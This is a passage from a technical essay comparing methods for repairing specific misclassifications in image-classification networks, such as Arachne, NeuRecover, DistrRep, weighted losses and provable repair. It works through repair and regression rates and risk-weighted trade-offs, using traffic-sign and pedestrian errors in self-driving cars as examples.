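|I_neg| and |I_pos| are the numbers of misread and correct pictures, so the formula uses shares instead of counts. In the earlier example, repairing all five targets now adds 1.0 to the fitness, while the change that breaks three of 200 pictures adds only 0.07 with α = 1. It still adds something, because greater confidence can outweigh a few broken pictures. The number α stands in front of the preserved pictures here, so a high value makes the repair more cautious. In the later version of Arachne it has the opposite effect.

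Arachne samples the correctly classified pictures at random, whereas NeuRecover selects those with the largest remaining error, since they are closest to being misclassified. The idea is that a change that keeps these borderline pictures correct will probably not break the others.

The training history contributed less to the results than NeuRecover's design suggests. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the complete method corrected 16.7% of all misread test pictures (the repair rate) and broke 4.1% of the correct ones (the break rate). Without the rule that protects improved pictures, the rates were 21.2% and 6.1%. Returning to Arachne's fitness function raised them much more, to 37.5% and 18.7%. Of the nine combinations of network and dataset that Tokui and colleagues tested, dropping the protection rule increased the break rate in seven. Dropping the condition that a parameter must have changed a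 lot increased it in only five, and on CIFAR-10 all three networks had fewer regressions without that condition.

### Repairing a single failure type

Tokui and colleagues first tested the methods on errors of every kind, and retraining usually did better. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, retraining had a repair rate of 36.2% and a break rate of 5.1%, and raised accuracy from 80.9% to 83.7%. NeuRecover had a slightly lower break rate but left accuracy almost unchanged. Retraining has an advantage in such a test because it can fix whichever errors are easiest to correct.

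The researchers then had each method target one type of error, either cats misclassified as dogs in CIFAR-10 or shirts misclassified as T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST. For this test, they raised NeuRecover's α from 1 to 5. The table shows the repair rate followed by the break rate. The repair rate covers all misclassified images of cats or shirts, not just those misclassified as dogs or T-shirts.

| Target and network | NeuRecover | Arachne | Retraining |
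|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, 8-layer network | 12.4% / 1.8% | 37.6% / 6.5% | 35.9% / 12.7% |
| Cat, VGG16 | 4.6% / 0.5% | 33.2% / 3.7% | 17.3% / 4.9% |
| Cat, VGG19 | 5.9% / 2.0% | 49.4% / 23.7% | 9.4% / 8.5% |
| Shirt, 8-layer network | 8.2% / 0.5% | 19.1% / 2.9% | 22.5% / 3.1% |
| Shirt, VGG16 | 2.0% / 0.3% | 9.5% / 0.7% | 15.3% / 2.8% |
| Shirt, VGG19 | 2.0% / 0.2% | 70.3% / 15.7% | 9.2% / 2.3% |

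NeuRecover had the lowest break rate in every row, but also the lowest repair rate. The two rates are hard to compare because they apply to groups of very different sizes. The test set for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 had about 339 misclassified cats and 8,088 correctly classified pictures. At its rates, NeuRecover corrected about 16 of the cats and broke about 40 of the correct answers. The change in accuracy also shows how many errors on other classes each method corrected.

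| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | Cats corrected | Other errors corrected | Correct pictures broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 16 | 57 | 40 | +33 |
| Arachne | 113 | 89 | 301 | −100 |
| Retraining | 59 | 464 | 400 | +123 |

(These are rounded averages over several runs, so the rows may not add up exactly.)

By this count, much of NeuRecover's advantage over Arachne comes from changing less. NeuRecover broke 2.5 pictures for each cat it corrected, compared with 2.7 for Arachne. The difference was larger for most of the other networks. For shirts with VGG16, however, NeuRecover broke about five pictures per corrected shirt and Arachne about three.

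The best method depends on how much harm each error does. If all errors are equally harmful, retraining is better, with a net gain of 123 correct pictures. But if each new error also has to be checked, and the checking adds r times the harm of an ordinary error, the net gain is 33 − 40r for NeuRecover and 123 − 400r for retraining. NeuRecover is then better when r is more than 0.25. Tokui and colleagues designed NeuRecover for this situation.

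The result changes if the target error is much worse than the others. Suppose a misread cat counts w times as much as any other error, and none of the pictures the methods broke show cats. Arachne then has a greater total benefit than NeuRecover if w exceeds about 2.4. For a stop sign read as "priority road", many developers would choose a weight far above that, and correcting 16 errors out of 339 would hardly be enough. They would also want to know which classes the 301 new errors are in. Tokui and colleagues found that Arachne's regressions were concentrated in one other class, dogs for CIFAR-10 and T-shirts for Fashion-MNIST. With retraining, the regressions were spread over many classes, and sometimes the same class had many improvements and many regressions.

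The comparison has other limits. Each network was trained for only ten epochs, so some of these errors might have disappeared with more training. Tokui and colleagues also had to write their own version of Arachne from the published description, because its code was not available to them.

### Traffic signs were missing from the test

The test on single failure types did not include traffic signs, so it did not cover the practitioners' request about stop signs. Tokui and colleagues used the German traffic-sign collection GTSRB in their other experiments, but left it out here because there were too few pictures of each failure type. Their best network misclassified 474 of the 12,630 test pictures. With 43 classes, there are 1,806 ways to mistake one class for another, so on average there was about one misclassified picture for every four failure types.

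The results for all errors together give some idea of how the methods handle signs, and they are not encouraging for NeuRecover. On the same network, it corrected about 64 pictures and broke about 204, and accuracy fell from 96.2% to 95.2%. Retraining corrected about 217, broke about 130 and raised accuracy to 97.0%, so it was the better choice here even for a company that cares mainly about regressions. On VGG16, NeuRecover had a slightly lower break rate than retraining (1.7% compared with 2.0%) but also a lower repair rate (18% compared with 30%).

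Sohn and colleagues came closer to the practitioners' request in the later version of their paper by using Arachne to repair individual confusions between German signs. They chose the most frequent confusions, each with only about 10 to 17 pictures in either half of the test set. Some repairs worked very well. For slippery-road signs read as warnings of wild animals, Arachne corrected all 13 pictures used for the repair and 11 of the 12 others. It failed on "no entry" read as "keep right", leaving slightly more errors than before in both halves. This confusion is one of the more dangerous on the list because a car that misses a no-entry sign may drive into oncoming traffic. None of the ten most frequent confusions involved a stop sign.

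A good network rarely misreads stop signs, so a developer who wants to repair this error will usually have very few examples. The developer could collect more with cameras in test cars, but this takes a long time because the errors are rare. The developer could also alter pictures artificially, but a repair that works on artificial dirt or glare may not work on real dirt or glare.

Some errors are also harder to repair than others. In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks* (2023), Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues at Kyushu University used Arachne to repair nine frequent errors, three each in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB, and compared the images it corrected with those it did not. Arachne mostly corrected errors that the network had made with low confidence, while high-confidence errors usually remained.

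This matters for stop signs because other safeguards are also least likely to catch confident errors. If a network gives a dirty stop sign a probability of 45% for "stop" and 55% for "priority road", the expected-cost rule already makes the car stop. If it gives "stop" only 0.1%, neither that rule nor Arachne is likely to help. The experiment covered only nine repaired networks and one repair method, so other methods may do better.

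Most of the side effects were on pictures the network had classified correctly but with its probabilities spread over several classes. Ishimoto and colleagues trained simple models to predict, from the original network's output alone, which correctly classified pictures an Arachne repair would break. These predictions were right 88% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of broken and unbroken pictures. Predictions of which errors Arachne would correct were right 72% of the time. Developers could use such predictions to decide whether to try a repair, or which pictures to check first afterwards. The result also supports guarding borderline pictures, as NeuRecover does, instead of a random sample.

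### Fujitsu's attempt to avoid every regression

At its strictest, the practitioners' concern is that an update should break nothing. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to achieve this at Fujitsu. Many of the company's customers are not IT experts, and they may expect that correcting a neural network, like correcting ordinary software, should not disturb functions that already work. Nakagawa and colleagues distinguish two levels of this requirement. The overall accuracy level requires that the share of correct answers not fall, while the instance level requires that no picture in the group under repair change from correct to wrong.

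The team trained a network to sort car images into seven classes, with security applications in mind. It divided 10,186 images into sets for training, validation, repair and testing. The repair targeted groups of images that were different from the seven classes. One group showed partly hidden cars, and the other showed front and back views. In a third experiment, front and back views were rare during training and became more common afterwards, to imitate a change in what the camera records.

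A confusion matrix doesn't record whether a sign was partly hidden, but developers could divide its cells by visibility, as they could by distance, and set a limit on how often the classifier mistakes a partly hidden stop sign for "priority road".

Nobody had recorded the network's training history, so Nakagawa and colleagues could not use the full version of NeuRecover. They used a simpler version, NeuRecoverLite, which selects parameters with a strong influence on misread pictures and excludes those with a strong influence on correct ones. Half of the particles in its search start from the network's original values, which makes regressions less likely. The main part of its fitness function is

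N_patched / |I_neg| + α · N_intact / |I_pos|,

to which the team added terms that reward a lower loss. (The printed formula divides the new loss by the old one, which would reward a higher loss. The description in the text says the opposite, so the fraction is probably upside down.)

The team also added an optional rule called "perfect intact", which sets a candidate's fitness to zero if it breaks even one of the sampled correct images, however many errors it repairs. The rule resembles the ceilings on failure types described earlier, with the ceiling set at zero. But it covers only the sampled images, usually 500, so a candidate that passes may still break others.

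Nakagawa and colleagues tried 66 settings by hand and ran each one ten times. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling, but the repaired model misclassified some images that the original had classified correctly. For front and back views, they found a setting without regressions at either level, though accuracy improved only slightly. They also avoided regressions when these views had become more common, but the improvement was even smaller. When they tried to rule out every regression in both the training and the test images, only "0 or 1" repairs remained. Some settings left the parameters almost unchanged.

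That outcome is understandable, since an unchanged network cannot have regressions. Under the strict rule, a particle that stays at the original values keeps its score, while one that moves and breaks a single image gets zero. Changing almost nothing is therefore the best solution unless the search finds a harmless repair. The absence of regressions in the best cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the team reported the settings with the fewest regressions on the test images, and some of the 66 settings may have done well by chance. Testing those settings on new images would be a better check.

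The α in the fitness function allowed a more gradual choice. As the researchers raised it from 4 to 6, both regressions and repairs decreased. When they doubled the sample of correct images from 500 to 1,000, regressions unexpectedly rose, although the search had more examples of what it should preserve.

Nakagawa and colleagues attribute this to the formula, which divides the penalty by the sample size. With α = 6, breaking one image subtracts 6/500 = 0.012 from the score in the smaller sample and 6/1,000 = 0.006 in the larger one. If there are 100 images to repair, each repair adds 0.01. Breaking one image to repair another therefore lowers the score with 500 images and raises it with 1,000. Developers who enlarge the sample would have to raise α in proportion to keep the same balance between repairs and breakages.

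The fitness function also gives every repair the same value, so a misread stop sign would count no more than any other misread sign in the target group. As a result, the search favours errors that are easy to correct or that have many similar examples, and neglects rare or difficult ones. Nakagawa and colleagues see this as a practical problem, because a customer may care most about a particular rare error. They call for methods that consider the importance of each case. In *深層ニューラルネットワークに対する分散型修正技術 DistrRep* (2023), Ishikawa and Arcaini describe a method that repairs several failure types at once and weights them by risk.

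## A driving benchmark with twelve misclassifications and three risk levels

To repair a network according to risk, developers need a list of failure types with a risk rating for each. The experiments on Arachne and NeuRecover had no such list and mostly targeted the most frequent confusion. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) produced a list for driving in its Engineerable AI (eAI) project, which Fuyuki Ishikawa led from January 2021 to March 2025.

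### Ratings from car makers

A working group with members from car makers and other companies defined the benchmark. According to the National Institute of Informatics' press release *Techniques for Effectively and Efficiently Mitigating Risks by Misperception of Image Recognition* (2023), the group sorted 12 failure types into three risk levels. The project's examples include a pedestrian misclassified as a rider (someone on a motorbike) and a train misclassified as a bus. The benchmark combines the results for all 12 types into one risk score.

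*Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, 2023) tests a new repair method using risk levels from these industrial partners. These ratings have a firmer basis than those in the sign tables described earlier, where the researchers chose the severities themselves. They are still judgements about what a car would do after each error, which depends on the car. The institute called the benchmark a prototype and planned further tests to account for each company's driving policy and data.

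The researchers made the images by cutting individual objects out of an existing dataset of driving scenes, as Ishikawa and Arcaini explain in their summary of the method. The network only has to classify each object, not find it, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a system misses a pedestrian altogether, the error that Cheng and colleagues rated as most severe.

Ishikawa and Arcaini describe the score as a combination of error rates that accounts for the size of each risk. Such a score can give rare classes a lot of influence. If a test set contains ten trains and the network misclassifies three of them as buses, the error rate is 30%, the same as for 300 misclassified pedestrians out of 1,000. The weighted-risk formula avoids this by multiplying each rate by the frequency of the true class. Developers who leave out the frequencies would have to account for them in the risk levels,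 for example by assigning a lower level to errors on classes that a car rarely encounters.

### Two rows and the limits behind them

The institute's 2024 poster, *eAIプロジェクト 自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術* by Ishikawa, Arcaini and Yoshioka, shows how the working group links an error to an accident. Each row of the benchmark lists a failure type, a driving scene, the hazard the error could cause in that scene, a risk level, the network's measured error rate and a verdict.

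| No. | Failure type | Scene | Hazard | Risk level | Error rate | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | Pedestrian read as rider | Pedestrian in front of the car | Car does not brake and hits the pedestrian | 5 | 4% | Yes |
| 002 | Rider read as pedestrian | Another vehicle close behind | Car brakes unnecessarily and the vehicle behind hits it | 3 | 35% | No |

The levels 5 and 3 imply a scale with at least five steps, but the 2023 press release mentions only three levels. The benchmark may use only some of the steps, such as 1, 3 and 5. The poster does not explain the numbering.

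The first row closely resembles the error in the Tempe crash. Geissler and colleagues' severity rule would not have counted that error as critical. The Japanese working group rated the two directions separately because each leads to a different accident.

The verdicts also bound the limits. An error rate of 4% passes in the first row, so the limit there is at least 4%. An error rate of 35% fails in the second row, so the limit there is below 35%. A common limit of 10% would produce both verdicts, so the two rows do not prove that a higher risk level leads to a stricter limit. If it does, the limit for riders is less than 35/4 = 8.75 times the limit for pedestrians.

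That difference is surprisingly small. If both scenes are equally common and the group chose the limits so that both rows allow the same expected harm, then misclassifying a pedestrian as a rider is less than nine times as harmful as the reverse error. Yet the first error can kill a pedestrian, while the second leads to unnecessary braking. In Czarnecki's examples from the hazard analysis, the limits for two failure types differ by a factor of 100,000.

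A limit of 4% or more is also very loose for an error that can kill someone. Czarnecki's example for pedestrians close to the car allows at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of missing them, which is 40 million times stricter. His figure applies to the whole perception system over half a second, whereas the benchmark tests a classifier on separate pictures. In a car, later pictures and other sensors could correct many errors, unless the network misreads the same pedestrians in almost every picture. The figures on the poster may only be illustrations, since it includes just two rows and does not state the limits.

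The two rows describe opposite errors, so repairing one can worsen the other. Suppose a test has 1,000 pedestrians and 100 riders. At the poster's rates, the network misclassifies 40 pedestrians as riders and 35 riders as pedestrians. Reducing the second rate to 20% would mean correcting 15 riders. In Sohn and colleagues' most aggressive repair of cats misclassified as dogs, a gain of 40 percentage points on cats came with a loss of 37 on dogs. At the same ratio, correcting the 15 riders would cause the network to misclassify about 14 more pedestrians as riders, raising that error rate from 4% to 5.4%. If the limit for pedestrians is 5%, the network would then meet the requirement for riders but no longer meet the one for pedestrians.

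A single score can hide this exchange. If the risk levels serve as weights, the combined risk before the repair is

5 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.35 = 1.25,

and afterwards it is

5 × 0.054 + 3 × 0.20 = 0.87.

The score improves by 30% even though the most dangerous error has become more common. The weights of 5 and 3 are assumptions for this example, but any weighted sum can have this problem. Developers can use such a score to guide a repair, but they still have to check the verdict for each row afterwards.

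### How DistrRep repairs each failure type separately

Li Calsi and colleagues tested a method called DistrRep, short for "distributed repair", on the benchmark. DistrRep starts with a trained network, a set of additional labelled pictures and the score that the repair should improve. Ishikawa and Arcaini call this score the repair evaluation metric, or REM.

DistrRep first runs the network on the additional pictures and groups the failures by type, using only the types that count towards the score. It might put 30 pedestrians misclassified as riders in one group and 12 trains misclassified as buses in another. It also keeps a set of pictures that the network classified correctly.

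For each group, the method then looks for the parameters that contribute most to that error, much as Arachne does. According to the poster, the project's repair methods narrow the search from millions of parameters to a few dozen at most. A second search finds better values for those parameters. This produces one specialised network per failure type. For example, one network mistakes pedestrians for riders less often but may have become worse at telling trains from buses.

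The last step merges the specialised networks into one. This is difficult because two repairs may need different values for the same parameter. For example, the repair for pedestrians might raise a parameter from 0.4 to 0.6, while the repair for riders lowers it to 0.1. The merged network can have only one value, so another search tests combinations of the repairs and selects the one with the best combined score. The risk levels matter most at this stage because they determine which repair has priority in a conflict.

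The 2023 version of *eAIプロジェクト 自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術*, by Ishikawa, Yoshioka and colleagues, explains why DistrRep divides the work by failure type. Earlier methods consider all wrong outputs together, so they do not distinguish a car read as a truck from a car read as a pedestrian. If there are 200 errors of the first kind and ten of the second, a search that counts them equally gains more from correcting 20 truck errors than from correcting all ten pedestrian errors. Developers could give the pedestrian errors more weight, but if the method has already selected its few dozen parameters using all 210 errors, it may have left out those that matter for the rare ones. DistrRep avoids this by selecting parameters separately for each failure type.

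### Results for EfficientNetB7

Li Calsi and colleagues tested DistrRep on three networks and found it more effective than retraining and than repair methods that ignore risk. Ishikawa and Arcaini give detailed results for one of these networks, EfficientNetB7, comparing DistrRep with four forms of retraining and two versions of Arachne. Two of the retraining methods use a weighted loss, which makes high-risk errors count more during training. One version of Arachne is the original design, and the other optimizes the combined score directly.

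The table shows the average change, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. A higher score means a lower risk. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Method | Change in score | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on added pictures | +0.33 (−1.09 to 1.20) | +0.13 (−0.44 to 0.25) |
| The same with a weighted loss | +0.17 (−1.14 to 1.36) | −0.05 (−0.22 to 0.16) |
| Retraining on added and original pictures | +0.87 (0.28 to 1.37) | +0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) |
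| The same with a weighted loss | −0.18 (−1.51 to 0.63) | −0.35 (−1.42 to −0.06) |
| Arachne | −1.09 (−2.57 to 1.03) | −11.77 (−19.92 to −6.30) |
| Arachne aimed at the score | +1.44 (0.38 to 2.94) | −18.30 (−20.38 to −15.24) |
| DistrRep | +7.57 (6.79 to 8.42) | −5.80 (−7.82 to −4.18) |

DistrRep improved the score in every case, but so did retraining on all the pictures with an ordinary loss and Arachne aimed at the score. Ishikawa and Arcaini's conclusion that only DistrRep could improve the score is therefore slightly too strong, though the other two methods' gains were small. DistrRep's lowest result is more than twice the highest result of any other method. The summary omits the scores before the repair, so it does not show what share of the risk DistrRep removed.

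The comparison with Arachne is the most informative. When the researchers set Arachne to optimize the combined score, its average result rose from −1.09 to +1.44. DistrRep optimizes the same score and reached +7.57, so most of its advantage must come from something other than the target. The obvious explanation is that DistrRep divides the errors by type, but it may also have used more computation. It runs a separate search for each failure type and then one more to merge the results, so if each search was as long as Arachne's, it tried many more candidates.

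With either set of pictures, the average score was lower with the weighted loss than without it, although the ranges overlap. A developer might have expected the opposite, because the weights are meant to make training focus on the errors that matter most. Ishikawa and Arcaini do not explain the result, which comes from one network with one set of weights.

Retraining's weakness in this experiment was that it changed very little. Neither the score nor the accuracy moved by more than about 1.5 in any of the reported results. In its press release, the institute criticises retraining for the opposite reason, that it "shuffles" millions of parameters and can have unexpected effects. Many individual pictures could still have changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right without much effect on the score or accuracy, as in the experiments by Tokui and colleagues.

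### Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable

DistrRep lowered accuracy by 5.80 percentage points on average, so the repaired network misclassified 58 more objects per 1,000 than the original. The repair also corrected some errors, so it must have introduced more than 58 new ones per 1,000.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many dangerous errors DistrRep corrected. Suppose it corrected k dangerous errors per 1,000 objects and introduced k + 58 ordinary ones, and a dangerous error counts w times as much as an ordinary one. The repair reduces the total harm if

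w · k > k + 58, or w > 1 + 58/k.

For the loss to be acceptable, a dangerous error has to be at least 3.9 times as bad as an ordinary one if k is 20, and at least 12.6 times as bad if k is only 5. Most people would consider hitting a pedestrian far more than 12.6 times as bad as an unnecessary slowdown, so the loss could be acceptable even with few corrections.

The calculation assumes that all the new errors are ordinary, but the published summary does not show which errors they are. Because the combined score rose, increases in high-risk errors cannot have outweighed the reductions. Many of the new errors probably belong to failure types that have a low weight in the score or are left out of it. A network with ten classes can make 90 different confusions, and a score that covers 12 of them does not steer the search away from the other 78.

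Some of those 78 may be harmless. If the repaired network mainly misclassifies more cars as trucks, the self-driving car will usually drive the same way. The network may instead have learned to output "pedestrian" more often. It would then miss fewer pedestrians, but it would also misclassify more signs and parked cars as pedestrians. If all 58 new errors were of this kind, a car that classifies 100 objects per kilometre would detect nearly six more nonexistent pedestrians per kilometre. It would brake repeatedly, and other drivers might run into it.

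Confusion matrices from before and after the repair would settle the question. Without them, the results are good evidence that DistrRep can improve a chosen score, but they do not show that the repaired network would be safer in a car. A company that has to investigate every new error, as the practitioners at Tokui and colleagues' workshop did, would also find 58 or more per 1,000 objects far too many.

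Developers could limit the loss of accuracy by changing the score, which DistrRep takes as an input. They could add a small penalty for every error outside the list, or reject any merged network whose accuracy falls by more than one point. Risk would probably improve less, but the developers would decide how much accuracy to give up. The comparison in the table, like the tests of Arachne and NeuRecover, does not include the simpler expected-cost rule.

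### Sixteen measures in the final report

The project later judged its repairs by a different standard. Ishikawa's annual report for the year to March 2024, *機械学習を用いたシステムの高品質化・実用化を加速する "Engineerable AI"技術の開発*, describes preparations for a final driving test and leaves the evaluation to the project's last year. According to the final report of the same title, which covers the period to March 2025, the team improved at least half of 16 measures of different misclassifications in driving scenes while meeting the necessary constraints.

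Constraints can rule out trade-offs that a single score hides. Sixteen separate measures are also closer to the poster's table, where each row has its own verdict. The final report does not explain how the 16 measures relate to the 12 failure types from 2023.

The result is hard to judge without knowing the constraints, because as many as eight of the 16 measures may have stayed the same or become worse. An update that moved each measure up or down at random with equal probability would still improve at least eight of them in about 60% of cases, so the number of improvements is weak evidence by itself. The result is much more impressive if the constraints kept the remaining measures close to their original values. If the constraints only ruled out very large losses, an update could meet them while making several dangerous errors more common.

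The report also does not give the size of the improvements or the risk levels of the measures that improved. Its description would fit eight small gains on low-risk errors as well as eight large gains on high-risk ones. For the project's medical work, however, the report gives a reduction of at least 50%, compared with earlier AI, in missed cases of rare, atypical lesions in two major cancers.

### When and where to repair

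DistrRep selects the parameters for each failure type once, before changing any of them, so the selection may become outdated during the search. Suppose parameter a is mainly responsible for misclassifying pedestrians as riders. Once the search has corrected a, most of the remaining errors may depend on parameter b, which the search cannot change because it was not selected.

*Adaptive Search-based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by repeating the parameter selection during the repair. According to Ishikawa and colleagues' poster, the method ran several searches in succession and performed better than a repair with a fixed selection. They take the successive searches as a sign that the responsible parameters do shift. The poster gives no figures and reports no test of this approach combined with DistrRep's separate repairs. Combining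 them would make sense, because a merged network may have different weak points from each of the specialised ones.

The timing of the repair may matter too. Developers usually train a network fully before they repair it. In *More is Not Always Better*, Mancu, Laurent and colleagues (2024) combined repairs with different lengths of training on two real-world datasets to improve accuracy on specific classes. They found that repairing earlier can help, but not that it always does, so a developer would have to try repairs at several points and compare the results.

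Researchers at Kyushu University, who also took part in the eAI project, developed methods that change more than a few parameter values. The institute's press release describes two of them. One transfers the visual style of misread pictures to training pictures, so that the network learns to handle kinds of noise that engineers cannot easily describe. This could help when engineers can see a dangerous error in the confusion matrix but don't know what triggers it. The other method changes the network's structure, and the team expected that developers could combine such changes with repairs like DistrRep.

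Transformers, a newer type of network used in most language models and many recent image classifiers, may need their own repair methods. Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) point out in *RepTran* that most earlier methods overlook the special structures of Transformers, and they developed a search-based repair method for these networks. DistrRep's results on EfficientNetB7 may not apply to Transformers, because EfficientNetB7 is a convolutional network, which processes pictures with small filters.

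A benchmark row can also be too broad to reveal unequal risks. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for repairing networks that perform differently for different groups of people, for example by misclassifying Black people more often than white people. A single error limit for all pedestrians could miss such a difference. If a network misclassifies 3% of one group as riders and 8% of another, and the second group makes up a fifth of the test pictures, the overall error rate is 4%, which passed on the poster. To protect both groups, developers would have to divide the row and apply the limit to each group.

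## Weighted retraining and formal guarantees for chosen errors

Search-based methods such as Arachne and DistrRep repair a network by changing a small number of its parameters. Developers can also retrain the whole network with more weight on dangerous errors, or use a method that mathematically guarantees the output for chosen images. Weighting is easier and works on networks of any size, but it gives no guarantee. The guarantees cover only images that someone can list or describe with a formula.

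### Weights in the loss function

Training lowers a loss, which for classifiers is usually the cross-entropy. For one picture x with true class y, this is −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls. To protect particular classes, developers can multiply each picture's loss by a weight w(y) for its true class:

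L = −(1/N) Σ w(y) · log p(y|x), summed over the N training pictures.

This class-weighted loss corresponds to a row of the confusion matrix. If a stop sign gets a probability of 0.3 for "stop", its loss is 1.2, or 12 with a weight of 10. The loss is the same whether most of the remaining probability goes to "priority road" or to "speed limit 30". To target a single cell, developers can add a term for the probability of each wrong class j:

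L = −(1/N) Σ [log p(y|x) + Σ v(y,j) · log(1 − p(j|x))].

The inner sum runs over the wrong classes, and v(y,j) is the extra weight for classifying y as j. Suppose v is 10 for a stop sign classified as priority road and zero for everything else. The loss for the same stop sign is 10.4 when the model assigns "priority road" a probability of 0.6, and 2.3 when it assigns 0.1.

Neither loss guarantees a particular error rate. One reason is that the loss depends on probabilities, while the requirement concerns the number of wrong outputs. If a two-class network gives two stop signs "stop" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.51, it misreads one sign and the total loss is 2.28. If retraining changes them to 0.45 and 0.49, the loss falls to 1.51, but the network now misreads both signs. A higher weight multiplies both totals by the same number, so the worse result would still have the lower loss.

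The weight also has little effect once the network has learned its training pictures. If the network gives every training stop sign a probability of 0.999, their loss is almost zero and stays small even when multiplied by 100. The network may still misread stop signs in new pictures. Developers can try several weights and measure the error rate for each on held-out pictures, but the evidence that the network meets a limit then comes from that measurement.

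### Five ways to weight a confused pair

Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization*, compared five methods for repairing errors between chosen classes. They define the confusion between classes a and b as the average of the two error rates:

confusion(a,b) = ½ · [P(b|a) + P(a|b)].

This measure does not distinguish between the two directions of an error. In the invented example at the start, network A misclassifies 3% of stop signs as priority road signs and 0.5% of priority road signs as stop signs, while network B has the two rates swapped. Both have a confusion of 1.75%, although A makes the dangerous error, classifying a stop sign as a priority road sign, six times as often as B.

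For images that can contain several objects, confusion means reporting two objects when only one of them is there. Bias is the difference between two confusions, |confusion(a,c) − confusion(b,c)|. For example, a network is biased if it confuses women with skis more often than it confuses men with skis. Bias also falls when the network gets worse for the group it had confused less often, so a lower bias is not always an improvement.

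The five methods apply the weight at different stages. A number ρ between 0 and 1 controls its strength, and a smaller ρ puts more weight on the chosen pair.

| Method | Stage | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted augmentation | Training data | The network sees pictures of all other classes less often |
| Weighted batch normalisation | Inside the network | The pair counts more in the averages that the network uses to rescale its internal signals |
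| Weighted loss | Loss | Pictures confused within the pair count extra |
| Weighted distance-based regularisation | Loss | The loss falls as the average internal signals of the two classes move apart |
| Weighted output smoothing | Output | The system multiplies the scores of both classes by ρ whenever one of them wins |

The weighted loss is ρ times the average loss on all pictures plus (1 − ρ) times the average loss on the confused ones. It gives extra weight to pictures the network currently confuses, whereas the pair-weighted formula above penalises a probability in every picture of the class. Output smoothing needs no retraining, so developers can use it without access to the training data.

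Output smoothing would be a poor choice for stop signs. Suppose a stop sign gets scores of 0.3 for "stop", 0.5 for "priority road" and 0.2 for "speed limit 30". Multiplying the first two by ρ = 0.1 reduces them to 0.03 and 0.05, so the system outputs "speed limit 30" and the car still drives on. The method can also turn correct outputs into wrong ones. A stop sign with scores of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15 ends up as "speed limit 30" too, because 0.8 shrinks to 0.08. Multiplying only the "priority road" score by ρ would give "stop" in both cases. Weighted batch normalisation has a similar side effect, since it moves uncertain images of either sign into other classes.

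### Results for cats and dogs

Zhong and colleagues tested the methods on six combinations of network and dataset. They targeted the confusion between cats and dogs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The table shows the results for the VGG-11 network.

| Method | Accuracy | Confusion of cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 91.97% | 8.10% |
| Further training without weights | 91.80% | 7.57% |
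| Augmentation (ρ = 0.9) | 91.87% | 7.24% |
| Batch normalisation (ρ = 0.7) | 90.70% | 5.39% |
| Loss (ρ = 0.9) | 91.29% | 8.66% |
| Distance (ρ = 0.1) | 74.02% | 9.08% |
| Output smoothing (ρ = 0.001) | 90.59% | 5.25% |

Output smoothing reduced confusion between cats and dogs the most, removing about 57 of the 162 such errors on 1,000 test pictures of each animal. But accuracy over all 10,000 test pictures fell by 1.38 percentage points, or 138 pictures, so other errors must have increased by about 195. This is worthwhile only if confusing a cat with a dog is more than 3.4 times as bad as the average added error.

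The researchers count a confusion as repaired if it falls by at least 25% and accuracy falls by no more than 1% of its original value. Output smoothing and batch normalisation both narrowly fail this test here because they lose too much accuracy. The researchers' statement that output smoothing reduces accuracy by less than 1% in every setting is therefore too favourable.

The average of the two error directions also hid an important change. The distance method eliminated misclassifications of dogs as cats but increased misclassifications of cats as dogs. If the cats were stop signs and the dogs were priority-road signs, this repair would have increased the dangerous error, in which a stop sign is classified as a priority-road sign.

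No method was best in every test. The weighted loss made the confusion slightly worse in this one, and Zhong and colleagues found that retraining with it was unstable on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The network misclassified far more dogs as cats in some epochs and far more cats as dogs in others. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects each, the same method reduced the confusion between people and buses from 23.3% to 12.4% compared with further training without weights, and average precision hardly changed. On the driving benchmark described earlier, a weighted loss did worse on average than ordinary retraining. Developers would have to try several methods on their own network and check each direction of confusion separately.

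### The stop-sign requirement as inequalities

To guarantee an output, developers first need to write the requirement as a formula. Let s_stop(x) be the network's raw score for "stop" on image x, with similar names for the other classes' scores. The network outputs the class with the highest score, so a requirement on the output can be written as a comparison of scores.

| Requirement | Condition on the scores |
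|---|---|
| The output is "stop" | s_stop(x) ≥ s_j(x) for every other class j |
| "Stop" ranks above "priority road" | s_stop(x) ≥ s_priority(x) |
| The output is never "priority road" | s_j(x) ≥ s_priority(x) for at least one other class j |

(Developers can add a small margin to each inequality to rule out ties.)

Each row sets a weaker requirement than the one above it. With scores of 2.0 for "stop", 1.5 for "priority road" and 3.0 for "speed limit 30", the network meets the lower two requirements but outputs "speed limit 30". If the score for "stop" drops to 1.0, the network meets only the last one. Forbidding one wrong output therefore still allows every other wrong output, including some that also send the car into the junction. The hazard analysis would suggest an intermediate requirement, that the output must be one of the signs that make the car stop.

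Developers also have to choose which pictures the condition applies to. They can list them, for example the 50 stop signs that test cars have misread. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a misread stop sign and requires the output "stop" with one inequality for each other class. With the 43 classes of German signs, that makes 42 inequalities per picture.

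The alternative is a region around a picture x₀, consisting of every picture x with

|x_k − x₀_k| ≤ ε for every pixel value k.

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.03 lets each value change by up to about 8 of 255 levels. The region contains too many images to check one by one, so a guarantee requires a proof that covers all of them.

### Repair as a linear program

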